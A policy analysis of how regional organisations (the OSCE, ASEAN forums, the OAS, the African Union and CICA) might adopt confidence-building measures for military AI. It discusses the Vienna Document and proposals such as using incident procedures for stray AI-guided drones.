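States can check one another's declarations through inspections, but each state has to accept only a few a year. Glod (2025) reports in *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox* that Belarus and Russia often used up their quotas early in the year by visiting each other, which left few inspections for other states. In April 2021 Sweden and Estonia suspected that Russia was not withdrawing its forces near Voronezh and sent personnel to check. They found no sign of stores, equipment or vehicles being supplied. Russia invaded Ukraine ten months later, which inspectors could not have learned from seeing one place on one day.

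A state worried by a neighbour's unusual troop movements can also demand an explanation, meet the neighbour, and call a joint session of all OSCE states. Ukraine used this procedure over Russian movements in 2014, 2021 and 2022. Glod concludes that the procedure is weak when a powerful state denies what is happening. The Vienna Document can clear up a misunderstanding but cannot stop a government that has decided to attack.

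### What has survived the war

Russia stopped accepting inspections in January 2022, citing Covid-19. Russia and Ukraine have both left the annual exchange. NATO and EU members send no inspectors to Russia or Belarus, under a policy they call "no business as usual". Graef wrote in March 2025 that no state had used the procedure on unusual activities for three years.

Most other states have kept submitting their data, and Glod reports that 52 of the 57 did so on time in 2023. Some states also share more than they have to. In a 2025 statement, *The importance of dialogue even during crisis*, the UK government said that it still gave voluntary briefings on exercises above and below the thresholds.

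Amending the Vienna Document is much harder than continuing to apply it. Delegations have proposed more than 100 amendments since 2011, but states have adopted only four minor ones. Any amendment on AI would also need consensus.

### Miotto's proposal

The most detailed proposal is Nicolò Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Miotto works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, but the views in the article are his own. He wants states inside and outside the OSCE to use the Vienna Document's provisions as models for voluntary measures. He does not expect states to amend the document itself soon.

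Miotto argues that these measures should deal with military hardware rather than software. Few governments would admit to a rival where their AI fails, and experts are unsure whether testing can show that AI systems behave as intended. If a country deploys AI-guided surveillance drones along a border, its neighbour may care less about how well the software works than about why the drones are there and whether they signal a change in military posture.

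| Provision | What states do under it now | Miotto's version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter II, defence planning | Report plans for forces, training, equipment, budgets and doctrine | Add AI budgets, research, AI-equipped weapons and new doctrine |
| Chapter II, follow-up | Ask for clarification; discuss the reports at an annual meeting and a seminar on doctrine | Discuss how AI is changing doctrine and the structure of forces |
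| Chapter III, hazardous incidents | Explain a military accident to other states through a contact point | Use the procedure for accidents that involve AI, and discuss them afterwards |
| OSCE Communications Network | Send official military notifications between capitals | Build up a shared record of AI incidents |
| Chapter IV, demonstrations | Show new types of major weapon to all other OSCE states | Include new types that use AI, and discuss what visitors saw |

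He sets aside the annual exchange of data, which he thinks has had enough attention, and the observation of exercises, which he thinks states would find too intrusive. He also considers only the kinds of weapon the document already covers, such as tanks, armoured vehicles and combat aircraft. That excludes warships and nuclear command systems, and leaves little room for headquarters software that recommends targets, which armed forces already rely on in war.

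Reports on defence planning would probably be the easiest to start with. Miotto cites cyber security research which found that even rivals are likely to exchange information on doctrine. Budgets would be less informative, because a navigation program may be a small item in a contract for tanks, and one government might count the whole contract as AI spending while another counts none of it. The OSCE seminar on doctrine, where officers could ask about such differences, is held only every five years. The last one Graef records was in February 2021.

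The incident procedure fits the case of the stray drone best. A state whose forces are involved in a dangerous accident should explain it to the other states, and must respond without delay if an affected state asks for clarification. The procedure applies whether the drone crossed the border because of faulty AI or a broken rudder, so states would not need to define AI first. Glod also thinks states could use the procedure for AI incidents.

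But Glod found that no state had ever invoked it, despite dangerous encounters. In September 2022 a Russian fighter reportedly fired two missiles at a British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea, and six months later another Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone near Crimea. Graef writes that governments manage such encounters bilaterally, if at all.

Under Miotto's plan for a shared record, states would report where an incident happened, what type of system was involved and what went wrong, such as an airspace violation or a misidentified target. States would probably report airspace violations more readily, since the neighbouring state may already have seen the drone on radar. If an AI system mistook a friendly vehicle for an enemy one during training, nobody abroad would know, and the army would have little reason to tell them.

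### Demonstrating a vehicle that drives itself

Under the Vienna Document, a state that deploys "a new type of major weapon and equipment system" must already invite all the others to see it. Miotto's proposal for demonstrations, which uses the example of an armoured vehicle that plans its own route and adjusts it on the way, shows how much a measure based on hardware can reveal.

At the demonstration, the vehicle might cross a training ground while soldiers move obstacles into its path. Officers would explain what it can do that the previous model could not. The host would not have to reveal the vehicle's software, algorithm or training data.

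| What a visiting officer might want to know | What the demonstration could show |
|---|---|
| Can the vehicle find its way around obstacles? | Yes, on the host's course and in that day's weather |
| What does the army plan to use it for? | Only what the host chooses to tell visitors |
| How many vehicles have the software? | Nothing beyond the vehicles on display |
| Can the vehicle also select targets? | Nothing certain, since visitors cannot examine the code |
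| Will it behave the same way next year? | Nothing, since an update could change it |

Adding AI to the annual exchange would have similar limits. If each state declared how many of its armoured vehicles could drive themselves, inspectors could count the vehicles at a base but could not tell which ones had the software. The 57 states would also need to agree on which vehicles count as self-driving, since many need a human for part of a journey. A demonstration requires less agreement because visitors see a particular vehicle doing a particular task.

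It is unclear when a state would have to hold a demonstration. A new tank with AI is plainly a new type, but an army could also install the same software in tanks it has owned for twenty years. If a software update does not count as creating a new type, the provision would miss many of the most important changes.

Miotto expects governments to take part because they want to show off their technology. Graef similarly argues that, in a time of confrontation, openness about military strength should help to deter opponents as well as reassure them. This gives states a reason to hold demonstrations, but a display meant to impress a rival may also alarm it. Conversations around the display may do more to build confidence. A visiting officer could ask who can stop the vehicle, or what it does when it loses contact with its operator, and compare the answer with what the host says elsewhere.

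A more immediate problem would be that the provision requires a host to invite every OSCE state, so a NATO member would have to show its new vehicle to Russian and Belarusian officers. States could hold a voluntary demonstration for a smaller group, but allies already have other ways to see one another's equipment.

### Earlier proposals, 2021–2022

Miotto's article followed several shorter proposals from the months before the invasion. In *The OSCE's Potential to Reduce Uncertainty*, a contribution to an OSCE meeting in May 2021, Vestner (2021) argued that it was too early to design detailed measures because nobody yet knew how AI would affect security. He suggested that states first tell one another which tasks they give to AI, how it fits into their command structures and how they keep it under human control.

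Anna Nadibaidze, then a doctoral researcher in Denmark, called for a political declaration, agreed at the OSCE, that humans would keep control over the use of force (*Commitment to Control Weaponised Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). This would be closer to a constraint than anything in Miotto's proposal, under which states would only share information.

In *Strengthening the OSCE's role in strategic stability*, a memo for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Favaro (2022) called modernising the Vienna Document "the obvious place to start". She proposed a voluntary exchange of information about what autonomous systems do and whether a human can override them, but acknowledged that military AI is harder to count and monitor than missiles. In the memo, which appeared six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, she suggested that like-minded states go ahead while waiting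 for Russia to become more cooperative.

No government made any of these proposals, although diplomats heard at least one in an official setting. Nadibaidze had written about AI for a 2021 essay competition for students and young professionals, which the OSCE ran with research institutes, including one in Moscow. According to the OSCE's *From AI to blockchain*, the competition drew 36 entries from 19 OSCE states, and the three finalists presented their ideas to national representatives that December. Miotto was another finalist, with an essay on using blockchain, a tamper-resistant digital record, to help control ammunition stocks. He and Nadibaidze later wrote together about military AI, so the proposals come from a fairly small circle of researchers.

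### What OSCE states have done

States discuss military matters in the Forum for Security Co-operation, an OSCE body in Vienna that works by consensus. Miotto reports that the Forum and the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly formally discussed military AI between 2019 and 2021, including whether states should update arms control agreements, among them the Vienna Document, to account for it. The general idea of extending the document has therefore reached the second of the five stages, discussion by states, while Miotto's detailed version is still at the first.

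Finland chaired the OSCE as a whole in 2025, but Spain put the subject back on the agenda as chair of the Forum. The Forum held a dialogue on the "responsible military use of new and emerging technologies" on 26 February. The OSCE's *1099th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2025), the official journal, records no decision. The speakers it lists include three outside experts and 19 national delegations, among them the United States, Russia, Ukraine and Türkiye.

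The European Union's *EU Statement on Responsible Military Use of New and Emerging Technologies* (2025) linked the subject to an OSCE code of conduct for armed forces, which requires states to guard against the accidental or unauthorised use of military means. The EU supported exchanges of best practices and principles for responsible use "in relevant fora" but did not propose a measure under the Vienna Document. Armenia called the topic "highly relevant", according to an OSCE document.

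Russia opposed further discussion. In a statement circulated by the OSCE, its delegate said that the subject had "absolutely no relevance" for the Forum, that the Forum lacked the expertise, and that one discussion was enough. He or she added that any attempt to bring it back would have "no chance of gaining consensus". Russia preferred to address the subject in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the UN Disarmament Commission. It suspected some European countries of wanting to use the Forum to promote their principles of responsible use and so settle the direction of the Geneva talks in advance.

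The EU's statement gave Russia some grounds for this suspicion, since it focused on principles and on rules for autonomous weapons. A proposal to use the existing incident procedure for AI accidents would have tested Russia's position better, because it would not have required agreement on principles.

Estonia, which chaired the Forum next, chose three topics that Britain said would keep the focus on Russia's war. Outside the Forum, South Korea, an OSCE partner, organised a conference with the OSCE secretariat on emerging technologies, including AI and autonomous systems. More than 140 participants attended.

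Switzerland made anticipating new technologies one of its five priorities as OSCE chair in 2026. It launched this work in the economic and environmental committee, according to *Switzerland launches anticipation of technologies at the OSCE* (2026) by GESDA, a Geneva foundation that took part. This kept the subject away from the body where Russia had promised to block it, but also from the officials who deal with the Vienna Document.

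Fifty OSCE states attended a Swiss conference in Geneva in May 2026. The Swiss OSCE Chairpersonship summarised it in *Anticipating Technologies* (2026), which the states did not negotiate. The summary covers quantum computing, water and energy as well as AI. The AI session was about using AI to prevent conflict, for example by analysing data for early signs of violence. The summary recommends that the OSCE strengthen "confidence-building and dialogue on emerging technologies", but names no measure for military AI.

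The Parliamentary Assembly has been freer to discuss the subject because its members are national legislators and their declarations do not commit governments. Its special representative on AI, the Italian politician Federica Onori, spoke about automated targeting in February 2026. Onori (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and political accountability, but did not suggest how states should report to one another. Bos reports in *OSCE Calls Artificial Intelligence Security Risk and Condemns 'Russian Aggression'* that an earlier Assembly declaration expressed concern that terrorists could misuse AI.

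### Whether the OSCE is the right forum

Russia, Ukraine, the United States and almost all of Europe belong to the OSCE, which already has contact points, a secure network between capitals and officers who know how to use them. A new forum would take years to acquire these advantages. Glod adds that states in general seem more willing to discuss military AI than offensive cyber operations. Russia has remained in the OSCE's cyber working group throughout the war.

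States can also agree on new measures after a serious breach of trust. They adopted the last five cyber measures in 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea. Graef gives two older examples. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 halted plans for a European security conference, but the Helsinki Final Act followed seven years later. The Stockholm rules were agreed almost seven years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In both cases neutral countries did much of the mediation. Finland, which led the first effort, has since joined NATO, so Switzerland and a few others would have to do more of it now.

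Russia currently rejects military AI as a topic for the Forum, and in 2023 and 2024 it blocked several Forum meetings on other topics by refusing to approve their agendas. Most NATO and EU members decline to discuss confidence-building measures with Russia while the fighting continues, because they think doing so would make Russia's violations seem normal. Even if Russia changed its mind, that would therefore not be enough to start negotiations. Graef suggests beginning with less political subjects, such as preventing incidents, or with the use of new technology to monitor agreements.

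The OSCE also has more basic problems. It called a special meeting on 19 November to discuss who would chair it next, six weeks before the end of the Swiss term as chair (OSCE, *Chairman-in-Office Cassis convenes reinforced Permanent Council to discuss future Chair*, 2026). The foreign ministers' meeting in Lugano ended on 4 December with a call to maintain the OSCE's "ability to act" (OSCE, 2026).

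AI is hard to count, which is a problem for the annual exchange but hardly affects the incident procedure. A government can start using that procedure without a Forum agreement on AI, but the other state must be willing to answer.

China's absence would limit even a successful OSCE measure. China is neither a member nor a partner, while Japan and South Korea are partners. Its absence matters little when a drone strays from one European country into another, but an American government may hesitate to tell 56 other states what its most advanced military AI can do if China is not sharing similar information.

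## ASEAN defence ministers and the ASEAN Regional Forum

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a bloc of 11 countries, runs three security forums, and China takes part in two. The third, a meeting of the bloc's own defence ministers, adopted a joint statement on military AI in February 2025. The OSCE has no comparable statement, although it has much more experience with CBMs. The ASEAN ministers promised little in theirs that another government could check.

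### Three forums

The ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting began in 2006 and is open only to ASEAN members. Since 2010 the ministers have also met eight countries outside ASEAN in the "Plus" format. AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026) lists the eight as Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They cooperate with ASEAN mainly through seven expert groups, whose subjects include maritime security, peacekeeping and cyber security but not AI.

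The ASEAN Regional Forum, founded in 1994, is larger than the defence ministers' meetings. Its participants include the European Union and North Korea as well as China, Russia and the United States. It has a standing group on confidence-building measures and preventive diplomacy (keeping disputes from turning into conflicts).

*CBMs and New Technologies in Southeast Asia and the Indo-Pacific* (Batongbacal, 2023), a paper for a workshop that the EU helped to fund, suggests different measures for the two forums. In the Regional Forum, countries with advanced weapons could explain them to smaller countries, which could ask questions and draw their own conclusions without agreeing to anything. The ASEAN defence ministers could go further among themselves and discuss inspections or limits on deployment, at least for equipment that several members own. Drones are a likely candidate because many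 of the region's armed forces are buying them. But a limit agreed only by ASEAN ministers would not apply to Chinese or American drones, which probably worry some members more than their neighbours' drones do.

### The joint statement, clause by clause

The ministers adopted their statement in Penang, Malaysia, two months after the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI. Regional consultations on the subject had taken place in 2024. The published statement has thirteen introductory paragraphs and four commitments (ASEAN, 2025).

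The first five paragraphs, which give the background, place AI among "non-traditional security challenges", a term ASEAN usually uses for problems such as disasters, piracy and terrorism. They also welcome the bloc's existing guide on AI governance and ethics. The sixth notes the General Assembly's resolution. The seventh lists the risks of military AI as an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict. Most of these are risks of war between states, so the ministers' concerns extended beyond non-traditional security.

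The ministers stress AI's potential in paragraphs 8 and 9. In paragraph 10 they recognise the need for safeguards, including "measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force", but refer each country to its own legal obligations. They note in paragraph 11 that members' defence establishments already use AI in military applications, without naming a country or a system. In the last two paragraphs they call for closing the gaps in AI between members and for exchanging information within ASEAN and with outside partners.

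The introduction commits nobody to anything. The four commitments follow the words "we hereby commit to".

| Commitment | Type of measure | The least a government would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Promote responsible use, "ensuring that accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines" | Closest to a constraint | Keep a person answerable for what its AI systems do |
| Promote cooperation that raises members' technological capabilities, for example by exchanging lessons learned, training or joint research | Cooperation, with some transparency | Support one activity of its choice |
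| Develop cooperation on AI, including through ASEAN's cyber defence bodies | Cooperation | Join in when one of those bodies discusses AI |
| Encourage the Plus expert groups to include AI "where appropriate" | Cooperation | Suggest it |

Only the first commitment's wording sets a limit. It restricts who may be responsible for a decision but not which decisions a machine may make. An air force could let a drone choose its own targets and still comply, as long as a commander remained responsible for the result. Only the introduction mentions human control over the use of force, which would restrict the drone itself.

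Exchanging lessons learned could be a transparency measure, but the second commitment presents it as a way to make members' armed forces more capable. That may reassure a country that fears falling behind, but it could also contribute to the arms race that the ministers warned of a page earlier, particularly if two members with a border dispute both used the training to field new weapons.

None of the four commitments obliges a government to do anything specific. The verbs that follow "commit" are "promote", "develop" and "encourage", and the ministers set no deadline and asked for no reports. OSCE states, by contrast, agreed that each "will nominate" a cyber contact. A defence ministry could claim to have met its ASEAN commitments after holding a single seminar on AI. The exchange of lessons learned has therefore reached the third of the five stages, a mention in an agreed text, but not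 the fourth. The ministers did not describe any of the four commitments as a CBM.

### What the defence institutes proposed

In August 2025, defence institutes from nine ASEAN countries met in Pattaya, Thailand, to discuss what the ministers could do about AI. ASEAN had ten members at the time, and only Cambodia, which was in a border conflict with Thailand, did not attend. The institutes' network, NADI, describes itself as Track II (unofficial), but many of the speakers were serving officers. Its advice is closer to official thinking than that of most unofficial dialogues.

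Several speakers wanted firmer rules than the ministers had agreed, according to NADI's *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025). An Indonesian institute proposed a binding code of conduct with "operational limits" on AI. A Malaysian institute suggested common guidelines first and binding regional policies in the long term. A researcher from Brunei's defence ministry wanted a code with common standards for managing incidents. Such standards could specify, for example, whom a government should call when one of its drones strays across a border.

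The joint recommendations omitted these details. The institutes agreed that the ministers should develop a code of responsible military AI and a code of practice, to make the use of AI ethical, transparent and accountable. They did not ask for either code to be binding, and mentioned neither operational limits nor incidents. *NADI Meeting on "Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence"* (2025), a summary by the Singaporean research school RSIS, uses milder wording, saying the institutes recommended that ministers "consider developing" a code.

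The Indonesian institute that proposed the binding code also suggested a regional centre for sharing intelligence on AI threats. Its speaker acknowledged that governments would have to weigh secrecy against the need to share data. Speakers discussed threats including deepfakes, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the use of AI by pirates and terrorists. Such a centre would help members warn one another about outsiders, much as the Czech Republic used the OSCE's cyber contacts to warn of attacks on hospitals. It would be less useful to two members that suspect each other.

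A speaker from Malaysia's defence university opposed creating a new platform and wanted to add AI to ASEAN's existing cyber defence network. The institutes recommended both creating a platform and adding AI to the network. They also called for a long-term regional roadmap and for using AI in the Plus expert groups, in defence education and in "confidence building measures". In that last recommendation, AI is a tool for building confidence rather than a source of risk to be reduced.

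Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman, a research fellow at RSIS, came closer to proposing a way to develop CBMs for AI. He suggested that armed forces try out AI in non-combat work they already do together, and design CBMs from what they learn in joint exercises. States would not have to agree on principles first, and officers from different countries would see how one another's systems behave. But they would learn little from a flood-relief exercise about how an armed patrol drone reacts to a foreign ship.

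### What the ministers took up

The chair of the Pattaya meeting was to send the report to the ministers through their senior officials. The ministers met in Kuala Lumpur two months later.

| What the institutes recommended | What the ministers adopted in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| A code of responsible military AI and a code of practice | Neither |
| A regional centre for intelligence on AI threats | No centre |
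| AI security as part of the cyber defence network's work | Guidelines and a roadmap for the network, with no reference to AI in the ministers' description |
| A long-term roadmap for AI in defence | None |
| AI in the Plus expert groups | Nothing beyond their encouragement of February |

In the Kuala Lumpur Joint Declaration of 31 October, the ASEAN ministers "welcome" their own AI statement but add nothing to it. They praise the defence institutes' annual meeting and, in general terms, the institutes' advice, but do not mention the recommendations on AI.

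Officials in ten countries had only two months to consider a code. The ministers did adopt guiding principles that day on another new subject, the security of undersea infrastructure. *ASEAN Defence Ministers Reaffirm Commitment to Regional Peace* (2025), a release from Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF), reports that Brunei, Singapore and Thailand had sponsored the paper on those principles. ASEAN ministers can therefore agree on principles for an unfamiliar field when a few members prepare them, and a code on AI would probably need sponsors too.

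The Plus ministers met the next day. Their joint statement (ADMM-Plus, 2025) does not mention AI, although the ASEAN ministers had asked eight months earlier that the Plus groups take it up. ASEAN's list of Plus statements from 2021 to 2025 includes none with a title about AI. Later in November, ASEAN's army chiefs discussed AI as a way to make disaster relief faster and more accurate, according to the ACAMM (2025) statement.

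The Philippines, which took over the chair for 2026, named AI as a key area for defence cooperation, alongside maritime security, disaster resilience and peacekeeping, as The Star's *Philippines aims to push for practical defence cooperation for Asean members* (2025) reports. But when Plus officials prepared for the ministers' meetings in May, they mainly discussed the role of young people in peacebuilding and the choice of chairs for the expert groups, according to The Star's *Philippines readies for high-level Asean defence meet* (2026).

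ASEAN's defence ministers met in Cebu on 28 October 2026 and adopted two texts, one marking 50 years of the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation and the other marking the 20th anniversary of the ministers' meeting. The second text may contain a line on AI, as the Kuala Lumpur declaration did, but *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* (Angeles, 2026) reports no AI measure. When the Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, opened the ADMM-Plus meeting the next day, his three priorities were international law, practical cooperation, and food and energy security, which he linked to the protection of migrant workers and seafarers.

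China sent only its defence attaché in Manila to the Plus meeting. According to Angeles, Chinese state media called him the lowest-ranking representative Beijing had ever sent. *Philippines rejects China's claim that it imposed 'obstacles' to ASEAN defence meeting* (Ariffin, 2026) reports that China accused the Philippines of putting "obstacles" in the way of its participation, and that Manila denied this. The Plus format brings Chinese and American defence officials together every year, but a dispute between China and the host can mean that China sends nobody with the authority to agree to anything.

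Singapore has since taken over the chair. The expert groups begin a new cycle in 2027, and that would be a convenient time to add AI to their work. Singapore also has more autonomous systems to show than most members. Priyandita, in *When Regulating AI, ASEAN Should Remain Committed to Responsible Behaviour*, notes that Singapore's armed forces displayed autonomous ground vehicles and drones at an exercise in the United States in 2023, and that Indonesia is far behind. If Singapore invited Indonesian and Malaysian officers to see the same vehicles, it would be doing voluntarily what Miotto proposed for OSCE states.

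### The Regional Forum's CBM group

The Regional Forum's group on CBMs met in Kuala Lumpur on 9 May 2025. Every participant except North Korea attended. The ASEAN Regional Forum's *Co-Chairs' Summary Report* (2025) is eleven pages long and does not mention AI. Its closest reference to the subject is a note that defence officials had discussed "the challenges of emerging technologies on defence and security" the day before.

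Participants proposed no workshops on AI for the following year. The United States proposed a workshop on terrorists' use of drones, and China proposed one on ferry safety. Australia and Malaysia made the proposal most relevant to AI, offering to run an online simulation for the Forum's directory of contact points. As with the UN directory, the scenario could be an AI-enabled attack.

If Singapore and Japan wanted to hold a Forum workshop on accidents with military AI, they would circulate a concept paper, collect comments and seek the consensus of all participants. Senior officials would then endorse the list of activities, and ministers would approve it. China, Russia, the United States or North Korea could each block the workshop at the consensus stage. A workshop that went ahead would therefore be acceptable to all four, whereas neither a NATO meeting nor a text passed by majority vote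 at the United Nations requires the agreement of all four.

The Forum's record in carrying out its plans is uneven. Participants' reports suggested that they had implemented 56 of the 107 items in its 2020–2025 plan of action.

| Part of the plan | Items implemented |
|---|---|
| Cyber security | 10 of 10 |
| Maritime security | 9 of 12 |
| Counter-terrorism and transnational crime | 14 of 21 |
| Non-proliferation and disarmament | 5 of 13 |
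| Institutional improvements | 3 of 22 |

Military AI would fit most naturally under non-proliferation and disarmament, where participants had carried out fewer than half of the items. These figures are uncertain because the Forum's secretariat struggled to assess many items. Their wording was ambiguous, and the organisers of many workshops had not filed a final report. A separate work plan on preventive diplomacy included a regional risk reduction centre, which governments had not set up.

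The group recommended extending the plan to 2026 while participants wrote a new one. It wanted items in the new plan to be specific and measurable, and noted a suggestion that any country proposing an item should also say how to implement it. An AI item that met this standard would have to specify details that the defence ministers' statement had left open, such as which officials would exchange what information and by when.

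### For and against informality

ASEAN governments usually work by consensus and voluntary cooperation, and avoid commenting on one another's internal affairs. Some analysts think this approach suits military AI. Most of the region's governments are modernising their armed forces, and Batongbacal warns that they may see any attempt to regulate new technology as interference with their sovereignty and self-defence. A government could misread a confidence-building measure as a way to keep the country weak. He therefore recommends a menu of measures that starts with sharing information and ends with constraints, so that each country can choose what it is ready for.

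Priyandita argues that talking about how soldiers and police use AI could itself be a CBM, because it would encourage governments to be more open. He concedes that starting such talks will be hard in a region where "sovereignty is paramount". Voluntary texts are also faster to agree on. ASEAN's ministers agreed on their AI statement within months of the UN resolution, whereas the parties to the CCW have spent more than a decade on autonomous weapons.

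Critics usually object that ASEAN's meetings lead to more meetings. Myanmar's speaker at Pattaya, a brigadier general, said that consensus and non-interference preserve unity and trust but can slow the adoption of strong policies on AI. The Regional Forum's own report gives the critics some support. It records a complaint that officials at a study group on cyber CBMs broke the Forum's rules of procedure when they split into small groups to discuss the next plan. Batongbacal, who is sympathetic to the Forum, also finds it hard to measure what its dialogues have achieved in any particular dispute.

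The objection applies more to vague measures than to voluntary ones. The UN and OSCE cyber directories are voluntary or only politically binding, yet officials can see who takes part. ASEAN also has specific measures. In the Kuala Lumpur declaration, ministers commended guidelines for encounters between military aircraft, a code for unplanned encounters at sea and a direct communications link between defence establishments. The ADMM-Plus ministers, including those of China and the United States, also backed using the link for timely communication among themselves.

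Those tools suit the stray drone better than anything in the AI statement. Ministers could agree that when an uncrewed aircraft crosses a border by mistake, the government that launched it will call its neighbour on the link within an hour, a commitment the neighbour could verify by whether it received the call.

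## The Organization of American States, the African Union and CICA

Neighbouring states in the Americas have had an agreed list of military CBMs, including cross-border communication, since the 1990s. The Conference on Interaction and Confidence-Building Measures in Asia (CICA) has its own catalogue. The African Union relies more on early warning and mediation than on exchanges between armed forces, but its Peace and Security Council has met three times on AI since 2024. Governments from all these regions also discussed military AI at a series of consultations in 2024, where many of them brought up the issues of armed groups and a shortage of experts.

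### The Americas

In the 1995 Declaration of Santiago, members of the Organization of American States (OAS) recommended advance notice of military exercises, invitations to observers and exchanges of information on defence policy and doctrine. They also recommended communication between the civilian or military authorities of neighbouring countries. A conference in San Salvador added to these measures in 1998. Members later merged them into a single list, and the OAS asks governments to report on it every year.

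A 1999 convention goes further, requiring the states that have ratified it to notify the OAS within 90 days of bringing an imported major conventional weapon, such as a tank or a combat aircraft, into service. The rule does not cover software updates to weapons a country already owns.

Governments could use parts of the list for AI without amending it. For example, they could cover AI when they share their defence doctrine, or ask about a stray drone through their border contacts. A proposal for an AI-specific measure would normally go to the OAS Committee on Hemispheric Security, which deals with the list.

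Governments' requests to the OAS on AI include training. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024), a study for UNIDIR, reports that many Latin American and Caribbean states had found the organisation's cyber courses extremely useful and wanted similar help with AI. Such courses would prepare officials to take part in a CBM, but would not give one government any information about another's weapons.

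The region's defence ministers also meet in their own forum, separate from the OAS. Afina (2026) notes in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that the October 2024 meeting, hosted by Argentina, included a working group on the responsible development, use and governance of military AI. Military AI as a general subject has therefore reached the second of the five stages, discussion by states, but no particular CBM has.

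### The African Union

The African Union's Peace and Security Council, which has 15 member states, can send peace missions and impose sanctions. It draws on a Continental Early Warning System that collects and analyses signs of coming conflict. They are meant to get mediators or troops to a crisis in time, and do not require neighbouring armed forces to tell each other about their exercises or weapons.

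The African Union Peace and Security Council first took up AI on 13 June 2024. According to its *Communiqué* (2024), it asked for two common African positions. A legal expert was to draft one on how the laws of war apply to AI. The African Union Commission, the organisation's secretariat, was to draft the other on AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development.

The council also gave the Commission nine tasks, including a study of AI's effects on security and "frameworks to oversee the responsible integration of Artificial Intelligence in military operations". An advisory group was to propose ways of governing AI, including military AI, and report every six months.

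Ministers first discussed AI in the African Union Peace and Security Council in March 2025. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing by a research institute that follows the council, reports that they repeated the call for a common position and asked for an African charter on AI. By the council's third meeting on AI, on 16 April 2026, the advisory group was working on a policy brief. But the study and the common position were still unfinished 22 months after the first request, and the council's *Communiqué* (2026) records that ministers asked the Commission to hurry.

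The council had wanted the position in time for a UN summit in September 2024. It has completed a common position before, on international law in cyberspace in January 2024, but AI is a much broader subject. Afina found that many African governments were waiting for the African Union's general AI strategy, adopted in June 2024, before completing their own strategies for security and defence. If they also wait for the council's position on AI, the delay may hold up their decisions about military AI.

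Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 decisions name a CBM for AI. The request for military frameworks comes closest, but it concerns how armed forces should use AI lawfully, and a government could follow one without telling its neighbours. The council also called for "continuous dialogue" on AI among member states but did not specify what they should tell one another.

In 2026 the council was more specific about using AI to prevent conflict, asking the Commission to gradually add AI tools to the early warning system for collecting data, mapping risks, building scenarios and making forecasts. It also asked the Commission to take ethics and limited capacity into account. Such tools could build confidence if two governments trusted the same forecast, but they could do damage if a model using false reports predicted an attack by one member on another.

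APAnews reports that Morocco's foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, called for African mechanisms for monitoring, early warning and rapid response, particularly against the manipulation of information. If a fake video showed soldiers from one country burning a village across the border, officials who could use such mechanisms to check it together within hours might prevent reprisals. Bourita presented the idea as a way to deal with AI's dangers in general, so governments would still have to agree to use the mechanisms between themselves.

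Much of the 2026 decision is about who owns the technology. The council asked for an African AI fund and wanted the Commission to explore a centre of excellence. It also favoured industrial policies that support technology transfer and the "disclosure of source code", so that African countries can catch up. Drone exporters are likely to resist, as Türkiye's stance on source code in the Geneva talks suggests. But access to the code would help an army explain to a neighbour why an imported drone had crossed the border.

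### CICA

Kazakhstan proposed CICA in 1992. CICA's members include China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran and Israel, but not the United States. Laos became the 29th member in October 2026. At that month's summit in Baku, leaders reaffirmed that they would implement CBMs in five areas set out in the CICA catalogue, according to Xinhua's *7th CICA summit held in Azerbaijan's Baku* (2026). The areas are military-political, economic, environmental, human, and "new challenges and threats".

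In May 2021, the CICA Secretariat (2021) circulated a draft of the current catalogue that shows how members negotiated it. The catalogue's military measures resemble those of the OSCE. States could exchange information on their forces and defence budgets, announce planned exercises and invite observers. They could also swap the CVs of top officers and invite one another's soldiers to sporting events.

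The measures are much looser than the Vienna Document. The draft describes them as voluntary recommendations from which each state may choose. It sets no troop threshold above which a state must announce an exercise, so the states concerned would agree on one themselves. A state that chose a measure was to carry it out "in good faith and to the full extent possible".

The provision relevant to the stray drone covers consultations about "unexpected and hazardous incidents of a military nature", especially near borders. Like the Vienna Document's incident procedure, it would not depend on a definition of AI. But the draft only has states "considering" a mechanism for these consultations, and Israel wanted the introduction to the military measures to let states consider the measures instead of undertaking them. That wording would make even considering the mechanism optional.

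The draft does not mention AI. The closest subject it covers is the security of information and communications technology, and members disagreed about that too. Russia proposed measures on sharing information about threats, cooperating against cybercrime and preventing conflicts, partly by discussing terminology. Israel objected that other forums already covered these issues. CICA has nonetheless adopted cyber CBMs, according to the think tank interface.

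Adding AI to the catalogue would require consensus, but a few members could start with the measures it already contains, using a procedure set out in the draft. If Kazakhstan wanted officers to compare how their border drones behave when they lose contact with their operators, it would first tell the chair. The chair would consult the interested states and choose one of them as coordinator. The coordinator would write a concept paper for a working group, and senior officials would have to approve it. States with no interest would not have to attend.

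Azerbaijan, which chairs CICA from 2024 to 2028, made digitalization part of the theme of its chairmanship, as Abdulla (2026) notes in *Azerbaijan leads key CICA meeting on digitalization and sustainable dev't*. Xinhua's account of the Baku summit mentions progress on digitalization but no measure on AI.

### The consultations of 2024

South Korea and the Netherlands held five regional consultations in the first half of 2024 to prepare for that year's REAIM summit on military AI, and Afina attended all five.

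| Region | Place and date | Co-hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Singapore, 27 February | Singapore |
| South-East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia | Istanbul, 23 May | Türkiye |
| Europe and North America | Online, 30 May | None |
| Africa | Nairobi, 6 June | Kenya |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago, 14 June | Chile and Costa Rica |

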